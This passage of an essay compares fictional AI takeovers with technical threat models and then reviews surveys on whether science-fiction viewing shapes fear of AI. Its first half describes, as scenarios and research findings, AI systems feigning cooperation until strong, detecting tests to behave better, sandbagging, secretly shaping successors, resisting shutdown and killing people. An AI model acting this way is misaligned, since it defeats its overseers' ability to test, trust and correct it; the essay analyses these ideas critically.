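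Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend the game's simplicity on the grounds that, like the prisoner's dilemma, it is meant to isolate one feature of many complicated situations. That is a reasonable defence of the result about doubt, which still holds in the later versions. It is a weaker defence of the assumption that the machine wants what is best for people from the start. The game shows how a machine with that aim could remain open to correction when it is unsure what people want, but not how engineers could train a machine to have the aim or check that they had succeeded.

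## How people would lose control, in the stories and in technical work

A machine with a reason to resist people still needs the means to do it. In films, the machine tends to get them quickly. It wakes up, takes control of some weapons and announces its terms. Most technical writers describe less visible routes, in which people give the machine much of what it needs. Someone who knows only the films might therefore watch for the wrong warning signs.

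### Awakening and training

Skynet becomes dangerous when it becomes self-aware, and AM when it becomes conscious. Colossus surprises its designer soon after he switches it on. In the technical accounts, a system develops its abilities and aims during training, and nobody can say exactly when it became dangerous.

*AI 2027* describes this process in unusual detail. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a system first to predict text and then to behave as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. This works, but later training on long, difficult tasks always rewards success and rewards honesty only where OpenBrain can check it, so the system learns to seem honest. It also learns to gather information and resources, at first to help its users.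 Reasoning through that purpose every time takes computing power, so the system gradually stops doing it and pursues information and resources for their own sake.

Agent-2, one of OpenBrain's earlier systems, mostly does what its makers intended. Agent-3 is honest only about things the training could check. Agent-4 knows that its aims differ from OpenBrain's and works against the company. The closest thing to an awakening happens during assistant training, when the system learns that it is an AI and what situation it is in. It could know this without being conscious. The AI Futures Project calls the whole sequence its best-guess speculation and says that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would have.

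The loss of control is gradual but still fast. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and makes a year's progress every week. Superintelligence arrives only nine months after the first AI that outperforms the best programmers. Forbin's claim that science is advancing by centuries in seconds is an exaggerated version of the same idea.

### Ultimatum and concealment

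Colossus threatens both governments as soon as they cut its link to Guardian, so their leaders know they have an opponent. Bostrom expects a clever machine to give no such warning. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines a future in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill innocent people. Engineers respond by making the systems smarter, and accidents fall. People conclude from good statistics that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a more general AI and test it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment. It cooperates, and more reliably as it becomes more intelligent. They let it out, and once it is strong enough it strikes "without warning or provocation".

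Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI system cooperating while it is weak, then turning against its operators once it is strong enough. Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* explains why a system might do this. A weak system gains more from cooperating than from fighting, and its operators can still shut it down or change its goals. Once it can take what it wants and resist its operators, it no longer has these reasons to cooperate, even if its goals haven't changed.

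Passing tests would then prove little. Suppose engineers give a new system a 70 per cent chance of being safe, a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and clumsy, and a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous but good at acting safe. A clumsy system fails each test half the time, and the other two kinds always pass. After ten passes, the engineers can almost rule out a clumsy system, which would pass all ten about one time in a thousand. But their confidence that the system is safe rises only from 70 to 78 per cent (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2)), and more tests of the same kind will not raise it further.

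Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn that begins without deception. An AI aims to make its project's sponsor happy, and at first it knows only how to do this by giving good answers and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it. Engineers who could read its mind during the early tests would have found no plan to betray anyone. In another variant, the AI accepts being switched off because it expects its makers to build a successor with a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way so that they trust the next system more.

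Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) describes the treacherous turn as a way to defend Bostrom's case for doom against an obvious criticism. But a theory that predicts good behaviour right up to the disaster is very hard to test beforehand. How reassuring a passed test is depends on how likely skilful pretence was in the first place. If the engineers in the example had put that likelihood at 1 per cent instead of 20, the same ten passes would have left them almost certain that the system was safe.

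*Colossus* anticipates part of the treacherous turn. The machine discovers the plot to disable its missiles, watches without reacting, and punishes the plotters at a time of its choosing. But it hides only its knowledge of the plot, and its opponents already know what it wants. A machine planning a treacherous turn would also have to hide its aims.

### Whether AI systems recognise tests

To behave well only in tests, a system has to tell a test from real use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published experiments on this. Models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a task was probably a test, and they covertly broke rules less often in those cases. Training models to avoid covert actions made such actions much rarer, but the models also mentioned testing more often, so some of the improvement may have occurred only because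 they detected the tests.

Test results can therefore make a model look safer than it is, but the experiments do not show that any model was hiding a long-term aim. A model may behave better in a test simply because the test resembles situations in which its training discouraged bad behaviour. The models also wrote down their suspicions, which a system intent on concealment would avoid doing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were also open in their written reasoning.

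In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is much better at this. It spots OpenBrain's traps because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work. But its concealment is imperfect. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4's internal workings, it does better on some safety tasks, a sign that it had been holding back. Detectors also flag thoughts about deceiving the company, but they have raised false alarms before, so the company cannot be sure that anything is wrong.

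### One machine and many copies

Colossus sits inside one mountain, where a hero can find it, but Agent-4 has no single location. Its individual copies do not mind being shut down, since this happens constantly in ordinary research, but as a group they protect themselves, much as a company survives the departure of its staff.

In one respect, films with a single ruling machine are less misleading than they look, because many copies of an AI can share the same opinions. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that one to five companies might each run a million copies of one to three leading AIs, which would leave about ten minds deciding almost everything. A model from the Future of Humanity Institute differs more from these films. It describes general intelligence as a collection of services, in which agents that pursue their own goals are just one type of product.

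*Colossus* was ahead of its time in showing two rival machines cooperate. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the United States and China agree to end their race by running a single AI on specially made chips. The new AI is supposed to serve both countries, but it serves the aims of the misaligned American and Chinese systems behind it. Forbin's government in *Colossus* tries to cut the link between the machines, while the governments in *AI 2027* ask for the merger as a peace treaty.

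*AI 2027 Response* argues that the two AIs would struggle to reach such a deal because one is far more powerful than the other. The same objection would apply to Colossus and Guardian if one were much stronger. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) adds more rival companies, and an American and a Chinese AI still form an alliance.

### Seizing power and receiving it

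The computer in *WarGames* tries to guess the launch codes, and the Entity takes over one nuclear arsenal after another. Colossus already controls the missiles, because its government handed them over and sealed it in. This part of the film most closely matches the technical concern that people will delegate a decision for what seem good reasons and then be unable to take it back.

Agent-4 gains its power more slowly and never leaves the company. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained this choice to Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The leading companies control most of the advanced chips, so an AI that escaped would fall behind the AIs that stayed, and the more it spread, the more likely people would be to notice. If it stays and people trust it, it can use the company's computers, and within months it may be making nearly all the company's strategic decisions because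 its advice is so good. Government officials see others getting more done with it and feel pressure to use it too. It also designs its own successor, which it secretly builds to serve its aims. Lifland thinks escape makes most sense for an AI that cannot shape its successor and so has little to lose.

The ending in which the race continues runs as follows.

| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
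| March 2027 | AI outperforms the best human programmers |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 outperforms every human at AI research |
| Late 2027 | A committee of officials and company staff votes to continue despite signs of misalignment |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence |
| 2028 | The United States and China agree to the merged AI, and robot factories begin to multiply |
| 2030 | The AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon |

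Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027, so people lose control about two years before the AI attacks them. It waits because it faces little risk of losing control and wants enough factories and power stations to manage without people. He does not feel strongly about the exact delay.

In *AI 2027*, people have a chance to resist, but it is little like the ones in films. An employee leaks a memo about the warning signs to *The New York Times*, and the committee has to judge ambiguous evidence while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, and humanity survives. Colossus has no off-switch, whereas officials in *AI 2027* agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres but have difficulty knowing when to use it.

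### Gradual disempowerment

*AI 2027* still has a villain, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without one. Every AI system might do what its users ask, and no person or machine has to plan a takeover.

The argument begins with the reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, so a state or company that neglects people tends to harm itself. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

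AI could weaken people's control first at work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so human needs shape most of what firms produce. A firm that replaces staff with cheaper and faster AI gains an advantage over one that insists on human approval for every decision. People stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes firms more dependent on AI. Wages may rise for a time and then collapse. As people's incomes fall, they spend less, and the economy shifts towards producing what AI-run businesses need.

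In culture, people might turn to AI companions, advisers and entertainers because these are patient, cheap and always available. Until now, an ideology that ruined its followers eventually had too few left to survive. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, harmful ideas could survive without human followers.

Governments extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Soldiers and police can also refuse an order to attack a crowd. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and used automated police would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to its population.

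These changes can reinforce one another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income. People can then buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies made rich by AI can also spend money to turn laws and public opinion in favour of more AI. People might remain prosperous but make fewer and fewer of the decisions, or, in a worse outcome, AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

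*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk without a single agent or defining event. No one issues an ultimatum, and there is no enemy to defeat. Someone might oppose any of the steps, but each looks like a better service or a sensible response to competition. "With Folded Hands" is the closest of the stories to this, because people accept the humanoids for their usefulness. But the humanoids all follow one directive and perform brain surgery on anyone who resists, so even that story has an identifiable opponent.

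Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical comparisons, without measurements of the process as a whole. The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not decisive, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters losing their jobs might well interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country that held back could lose ground to those that did not, and that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

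### Forecasts written as stories

Technical writers also tell stories. Bostrom's account of the treacherous turn includes a Cassandra whose warnings are ignored, and it ends with a line that echoes *Star Trek*: "And so we boldly go toward our doom." The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) compared such predictions with those of H. G. Wells and Jules Verne, "who were often wrong, though sometimes right". He complained that Bostrom called AI dangerous without diagnosing its methods in detail. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise what they call "speculative non-fiction about AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can do almost any mental work a person can.

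Kokotajlo introduced AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* on a discussion forum by calling it "this story" and hoping it would "rhyme with reality", according to the copy posted there. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Lifland told Filan that a scenario feels more pressing or real to readers than an abstract argument. If narrative transportation works as psychologists describe it, a film persuades people in much the same way.

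Unlike a plot, a forecast can turn out to be wrong. *Terminator 2* set its nuclear war on 29 August 1997, and the film was no worse when no war happened that day. The AI Futures Project says on its *AI 2027* website that its goal is predictive accuracy, and it attaches dates to its claims and offers prizes for the best rival scenarios. Its members worked through the events period by period without aiming for a particular ending, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander credits the accompanying research with turning a "cool story" into a contribution to debate. The group adjusted the model behind its dates after a critic who writes as titotal found faults in it, though Lifland still rejects titotal's doubts about the value of such exercises.

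Forecasters also revise their estimates. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo thought AGI was as likely to arrive before 2028 as after it. Lifland later put that midpoint at about 2030, though he added that recent progress might bring it forward again. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had already suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case, faster than most of the futures its authors expected. These qualifications are honest, but they make the scenario harder to refute, because if 2027 ends without superintelligence, the group can fairly say that the year was never its middle estimate.

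Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. If ten independent details each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 11 per cent of the time. Lifland recalls putting the probability of the goal he and his colleagues chose for the AI at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He also thinks a misaligned AI would be less than 50 per cent likely to kill everyone, the event that most resembles a film.

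A realistic scenario needs a few unlikely events, even though the particular ones its writers choose will probably be wrong. Lifland imagines a 3 per cent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include such an event, but the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent.

In a scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable escapes from its company and later spreads an engineered disease. They present the details as illustration and defend only the ending. This means they don't have to show that each detail is probable, but it also leaves readers with no dates or intermediate events to check. Agent-4, the AI in *AI 2027*, stays inside its company, so the two scenarios differ on a central question of strategy. Both draw on much of the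 same theory, which suggests that this part of each story rests on judgement rather than established findings.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a premise of most of these scenarios. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which changed the world without becoming a rival to humanity. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they object that both utopians and dystopians tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

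Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case concerns speed. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from developing it into products and from its spread through society. A model's high test score does not show that a product built on it will be useful, and people need time to adapt their work to a new product. According to Aalborg University, which assigns the essay to students, it concludes that the effects will take decades and that existing institutions are sufficient to keep people in control. In the outline that Stephens quotes in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and recommend resilience as the main protection against catastrophe. On this view, Agent-4 would not receive so much authority within months, and people would have years to learn from its failures.

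*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. Even if they do, that has no bearing on whether it is true. *AI 2027* suggests a better reply. AI companies can use their own systems for research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent rapid progress inside one company. Even there, physical limits matter. In the scenario, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 to speeding up progress fiftyfold.

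A single impressive or disappointing model will not settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because their thesis did not depend on that model. They also acknowledged that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost self-evident to the people who hold them.

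Gradual disempowerment is a harder challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor because it can happen even if AI spreads slowly. They rely on existing institutions to keep people in control, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to serve people less once those institutions no longer need human workers. They propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from that of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in institutions would look justified if both measures rose for years and voters could still overrule the results, but misplaced if governments and companies could no longer overrule AI without unacceptable losses, even if no machine had ever threatened anyone.

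## Surveys of viewers and the general public

If films have taught people to expect a machine takeover, frequent viewers of science fiction should expect one more often than other people. Researchers in the United States have tested this by asking people about both their viewing habits and their beliefs. A British survey asked which ideas about AI people had heard of and which they thought likely, but not what they watched. Most of the published figures predate the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, so they may not describe what people think now.

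### What people said about AI

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal put eight statements about the future of AI to a British sample, four meant as hopes and four as fears. A market research agency ran the online survey for the BBC and weighted the 1,078 respondents to match the population. The 85 per cent who had heard of AI said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, and rated from 1 to 10 how it made them feel and how likely it was. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3 on a scale from concern to excitement, and "likely" means a score of 8 to 10.

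| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the need for people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen military power with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Please us so well that we prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
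| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make our bodies more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The statement about computers becoming more powerful than us, which Cave and colleagues label "Uprising", comes closest to the plots of *Colossus* and *The Terminator*. Many respondents had heard of the idea and found it worrying, but two other ideas worried more people. Three in ten thought it likely, 16 per cent thought it unlikely, and more than half gave a score in between.

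Familiarity with an idea was not closely tied to belief in it. Fewer people had heard about smarter weapons than about computers becoming more powerful than humans, but more people thought the weapons were likely. A film can apparently make an idea well known without convincing people of it. However, these totals cover the whole sample, so they cannot show whether the people who knew the takeover story were also the ones who believed it.

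Few people mention an AI takeover unprompted. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Only 56 of them, about 3 per cent, mentioned the end of the world or machines taking over. That spring, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, gave 1,222 Americans a list of things AI might be able to do, and 228 of them, or 19 per cent, ticked "take over the world". Replacing human jobs (624) and running surveillance on people (532) were each ticked by more than twice as many.

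A headline about how many people fear a takeover could therefore use 3 per cent or 19 per cent for the same country in the same season. The lower figure is the share of people who had the idea uppermost in their minds, and the higher is the share who would agree with it when they saw it written down, including some who had never given it much thought.

People also mentioned films less often than commentators might expect. In the survey by Brewer and colleagues, 11 per cent answered with something from science fiction, but only 35 people (under 2 per cent) named *The Terminator* or Skynet, while 29 per cent mentioned robots. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots and only 14 people mentioned fiction. The film they named most often was *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), whose main character is a robot child who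 wants to be loved.

Many people may still associate AI with images from films. Nader and colleagues asked respondents to select from a list the images they associated with AI in entertainment. Respondents chose helpful robots most often (647 times), followed by killer robots (527 times). About half of the sample was optimistic about the future of AI and a fifth was pessimistic, so many of those who chose killer robots cannot have been expecting them in reality.

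None of these questions shows why people thought AI might be dangerous. One person might expect a machine to hate humanity, as AM does in Ellison's story. Another might expect its makers to give it the wrong goal. A third might worry that a government will use an obedient machine against its own citizens, and a fourth that a machine with no interest in people will destroy them while doing something else. All four could agree that AI might "take over the world". They could also agree that computers might become more powerful than us, as could someone who expects the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

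Asking people why AI might harm humanity would be a much better test of the films' influence, because hatred and contempt are common motives in fiction but rare in technical arguments. If keen viewers chose error or misuse as the reason as often as similar people who watch few such films, it would be harder to argue that the films do more than make the danger vivid.

Some remarks from small discussion groups suggest that people do distinguish these reasons. Before their survey, Nader and colleagues showed clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron* to students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. Only one participant called doomsday scenarios realistic, and that person rejected the film version. They expected an AI that was brilliant in one respect and extremely stupid in another to destroy the world by accident while trying to improve some product, which is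 close to Bostrom's paperclip example. Another participant blamed misuse, thinking that "someone would cause a doomsday scenario with AI". Neither expected a real machine to be hostile, although they had just watched a hostile one on screen. But students of computing and film-making on one campus are a poor guide to the general public, and Nader and colleagues did not treat them as representative.

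### Whether science fiction viewers answer differently

In 2015 Liang and Lee surveyed 1,541 American adults and found that people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* ("The social impact of science fiction's images of AI and robots"), reports that Liang and Lee measured viewing on a seven-point scale and that the link remained after they controlled for demographics. About 26 per cent of respondents reported moderate or high fear.

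*The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Bo, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2024) reports a statistically significant but very weak correlation of 0.06 between watching science fiction and fear, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If viewing and fear both follow a bell curve, about 52 of every 100 people in the half of the sample that watches more science fiction would be in the more fearful half, compared with 48 of every 100 in the half that watches less. A survey of this size can detect such a difference, but nobody could use a person's viewing to guess how frightened they were.

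Nader and colleagues asked respondents where they got their information about AI, and 560 ticked entertainment, almost as many as ticked the news (572). Those who ticked entertainment were not significantly more likely than the rest to believe that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs or run surveillance, but so were people who ticked the news.

Even the two links with jobs and surveillance may result from the questionnaire's design. Respondents could tick as many sources and as many abilities as they liked. People who tick boxes freely will report more sources and credit AI with more abilities, so the two would be correlated even if respondents had learned nothing about AI from entertainment.

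Nader and colleagues did find a link when they asked a different question, whether entertainment portrays AI realistically. They report that people who said yes were 1.3 times as likely to believe AI could take over the world, with a p-value of 0.005, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference. The counts they print give weaker evidence of a link. Among people who thought the portrayals realistic, 108 of 455 (24 per cent) believed a takeover was possible, compared with 33 of the 175 (19 per cent) who disagreed. On those counts, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The published test may have included people who neither agreed nor disagreed about realism, whom the printed counts leave out.

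Finding the films realistic also doesn't necessarily mean that a person learned anything from them. People who already believe that machines could take over, perhaps from the news, have good reason to call a film about it realistic. The survey recorded both answers at the same time, so it cannot show which view came first.

People who found screen portrayals of AI realistic were more often optimistic about AI than those who did not (83 per cent against 64 per cent, excluding people who were neither optimistic nor pessimistic). They were also much more willing to imagine an affectionate relationship with an AI. One reason may be that people had gentler or more mixed stories in mind. When asked about particular titles, 54 per cent called the love story *Her* (2013) realistic, compared with 35 per cent for the *Terminator* films.

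Brewer and colleagues came closest to measuring actual viewing by asking people how often they watched science fiction, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. They scored support for AI from 0 to 4 by averaging three answers, on developing it, funding research into it and banning it altogether. Six months later they interviewed 1,205 of the same people again, so they could see whose support had changed.

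Overall, viewing had no significant connection with support for AI in March or with the change in support by the autumn, although later writers sometimes cite this survey as evidence that science fiction viewers support AI. Given the margin of error, the difference in change between people who hardly ever watched and people who watched nearly every day was probably between -0.1 and 0.2 points. An average effect much larger than that over those six months is unlikely, so the lack of a significant result was not just due to too few respondents.

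The link between science fiction viewing and support varied with how often people followed technology news. Among those who followed it nearly every day, people who often watched science fiction had a predicted support of 2.89, compared with 2.30 for those who rarely watched it. Among people who seldom followed such news, viewing made hardly any difference. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable to AI at the time, made the friendly machines on screen seem plausible and the menacing ones seem exaggerated.

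By contrast, keen viewers who often talked about new technology with friends, family or colleagues had lower predicted support (1.77) than those who hardly ever did (2.65). People may find menacing machines more interesting to talk about than helpful ones, but this is a guess, since nobody recorded the conversations.

Many people who read technology news every day probably also talk about technology every day, and for them the two patterns would largely cancel out. Based on the published coefficients, a person who did both and watched science fiction nearly every day would be only about 0.2 points less supportive than a similar person who rarely watched it. Together, the patterns involving news, viewing and conversation explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in support. They are worth further research but are a weak basis for predicting how a film will affect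 anyone.

Whether science fiction viewers support a technology more than other people do also depends on the technology. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 Americans about mind uploading (copying a human consciousness into a computer) and terraforming (making another planet habitable). Frequent science fiction viewers were more supportive of both, even though films and television series often show these technologies going badly wrong. The survey did not measure attitudes to AI or fear of a takeover. By contrast, Pintér reports that Young and Carpenter found science fiction viewers more opposed to autonomous weapons.

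These results are compatible, since a fan might enjoy the idea of living on Mars and still object to a weapon that chooses its own targets. But "science fiction" is a very broad category in all these surveys. A person who watches *Star Trek* every evening, with its loyal android Data, gets the same score as one who watches *The Terminator* every evening. If the first becomes more hopeful and the second more afraid, the survey will show no effect.

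### How self-selection can reverse a result

People choose what they watch, so a simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers can't separate the effect of the films from the attitudes viewers already had. Someone who loves technology, for example, may seek out films about robots and already support AI before watching them.

Suppose there are 100 technology enthusiasts and 100 other people, and that 80 of the enthusiasts and 20 of the others watch films about AI. Without the films, 80 per cent of the enthusiasts and 30 per cent of the others would support AI. Suppose also that watching the films lowers viewers' support by 10 percentage points in both groups.

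| Group | Watch | Supporters among them | Do not watch | Supporters among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Others | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

The films put people off AI, but a researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude the opposite, because it shows 60 per cent support among viewers and 40 per cent among non-viewers. Viewers are more favourable overall only because most of them were enthusiasts to begin with.

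The same mechanism can hide a strong effect. If watching lowered support by 30 points in each group, then 40 of the 80 enthusiastic viewers would still support AI, and none of the 20 other viewers would. Support would be 40 per cent among viewers, the same as among non-viewers. A survey would find no relationship between watching and support, although the films had changed the minds of 30 of every 100 viewers.

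Self-selection can just as easily make films seem to cause fear. People who are already anxious about machines may be drawn to films about them. Even a slight tendency of this kind would be enough to produce a correlation as small as the one Liang and Lee found.

Researchers can correct for enthusiasm if they measure it. In the example, comparing enthusiasts only with enthusiasts, and others only with others, reveals the 10-point loss. Brewer and colleagues similarly adjusted for education, income, political views, trust in scientific authority, reliance on technology and total television viewing. But they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a childhood love of gadgets.

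Their second interview is a better safeguard because it let them compare people who had started with the same level of support. This accounted for much of the enthusiasm that viewers already had. But the test covers only six months. A person who saw *The Terminator* as a teenager in 1984 and has distrusted computers ever since would have given much the same answer in March and in October, so the test would miss the film's influence. Cultivation, the slow effect of years of viewing, could therefore have happened before the first interview. The survey is good evidence against a sizeable average effect of current viewing habits in 2020, but it provides little evidence about the effect of growing up with the films.

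About 38 per cent of the original respondents did not take part in the second interview. If keen viewers who had turned against AI were especially likely to drop out, the results would undercount them. There is no particular reason to suspect this, but the answers of those who stayed cannot rule it out.

### Asking people where their ideas came from

A researcher could avoid some of this arithmetic by asking people directly whether films had influenced them, but people often don't know. Someone may remember the idea that a machine will resist being switched off but forget whether it came from *Terminator 2*, a newspaper or a friend. People who know the film only from jokes could sincerely deny that it influenced them.

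Pride can also distort the answers, because people may feel childish admitting that a killer robot shaped their view of technology but find it easy to blame films for other people's fears. Nader and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of news and entertainment depends on people reporting their sources accurately. Most respondents had more than one source, and someone who heard about AI from a film and then from a news report about that film could reasonably tick either box or both.

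In the survey by Brewer and colleagues, people who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention a fictional AI when asked what came to mind, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger out of control. People who mentioned a fictional AI were neither more nor less supportive of real AI than everyone else. Viewing seems to have given people examples to name without measurably worsening their opinion of AI.

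In a 2008 British study summarised by Pintér, Hughes and Kitzinger held 20 discussion groups and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often referred to science fiction, but frequently as a joke, a criticism or a quick way to express a conviction they already held. If people talk about AI in the same way, someone who says "it'll be Skynet next" may be mocking the fear, or may be worried about something else, such as their employer's new software. A researcher who counts that remark as evidence of *The Terminator*'s influence is probably learning more about the speaker's vocabulary than their beliefs.

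Researchers sometimes suggest a cause that their survey data don't establish. In an Italian survey, Sartori and Bocca found that people born between 1997 and 2003 were much more afraid of AI than older people. Pintér reports that they attributed this partly to dark series and films such as *Black Mirror*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina*. They may be right, but young adults also had other reasons for concern, including careers that AI might disrupt, and the age difference alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

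Kitzinger has gone further and called science fiction an alibi. In Pintér's account of her 2010 article, she argues that scientists and policy-makers blame films for public worries about technology so that they can dismiss the worries without discussing them. Films may still influence the public, but her argument is a reason to be careful with expert testimony about that influence, because an expert who wants the public to accept a technology has something to gain from believing that public fears about it come from Hollywood.

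The groups who know the takeover story best are not obviously the most worried about AI. In Britain, 48 per cent of men and 39 per cent of women had heard that computers might become more powerful than humans. In the American survey by Brewer and colleagues, women were less supportive of AI than men, and their support also changed less favourably over six months. If knowing the story were the main source of unease about AI, one would expect men to be less supportive than women. This is only a hint, because the two surveys come from different countries and ask different questions.

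### Two reviews that disagree

Bo and colleagues reviewed studies from 2011 to 2023 and concluded that negative portrayals in science fiction "significantly increase fear and anxiety towards AI". Pintér, who covered English-language research up to 2025, concluded that the effect on lay people is complex and depends strongly on context. The disagreement comes more from how the reviewers chose and interpreted studies than from new evidence.

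Bo and colleagues call their review systematic, which normally means that reviewers search databases by fixed rules so that they cannot simply pick studies they like. But their search terms included phrases such as "Impact of Negative Stereotypes" and "Consequences of Negative Stereotypes", which biased the search towards papers whose authors already assumed that the portrayals do harm. Such a search could easily miss a study that tested neutrally whether viewing is related to attitudes. The review lists nine studies (though its text sometimes counts eight) and does not include the survey by Brewer and colleagues, which was published in 2022, well within the review's date range.

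Several of the nine could not have measured an effect on audiences. These include Gunkel's critical analysis of how stories frame the ethics of AI, Cave and Dihal's classification of the hopes and fears in more than 300 works, and a comparison of 292 Chinese and American news articles about the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Bo and colleagues cite the AlphaGo study to support their claim that young people are especially susceptible to negative portrayals, although it did not study young people.

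Bo and colleagues also summarise individual studies in ways that favour their review's conclusion. They report Nader and colleagues' finding that people who got their information from entertainment were more likely to believe AI could take jobs or conduct surveillance. They omit that people who relied on the news showed much the same pattern, and that entertainment had no significant link with belief in a takeover. The takeover result is the one in the paper most relevant to a review about malevolent machines in fiction. Bo and colleagues also attribute the figure of 26 per cent with heightened fear to a 2011 article by Łichocki and others, whereas Pintér attributes it to Liang and Lee's survey. If Pintér is right, the review has counted one survey as two pieces of evidence.

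The correlation of 0.06 is therefore the review's most direct measurement of the relationship between viewing and fear. It is far too small to support the claim that science fiction significantly increases fear, except in the statistical sense that it probably differs from zero. In their discussion, but not in the abstract, Bo and colleagues call the results mixed, rate most of the studies as medium quality and ask for more rigorous research.

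Pintér's review is broader and fits the surveys better. He includes Brewer and colleagues' finding that viewing alone did not predict support, and he treats audiences as people who use and criticise stories as well as absorb them. But he did not weight the studies by quality or combine their numbers, so he applies the word "complex" to results of very different strength. He describes Liang and Lee's link between viewing and fear as moderate, which overstates a correlation of 0.06. He also takes the high realism score for *Black Mirror* as a sign that science fiction shapes American perceptions of AI, though people may have judged the series realistic because it matched what they already thought.

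His claims about gaps in the research are better supported. He finds few experiments that directly measure how science fiction changes attitudes, and no studies that follow the same people over the long term. The longest interval in the surveys discussed here is six months, a small fraction of a childhood spent watching films about machines. To come much closer to testing the claim that these stories formed a generation's fears, a survey could start with teenagers, record which films they see and ask them every few years why they think AI might be dangerous.

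## Experiments with audiences

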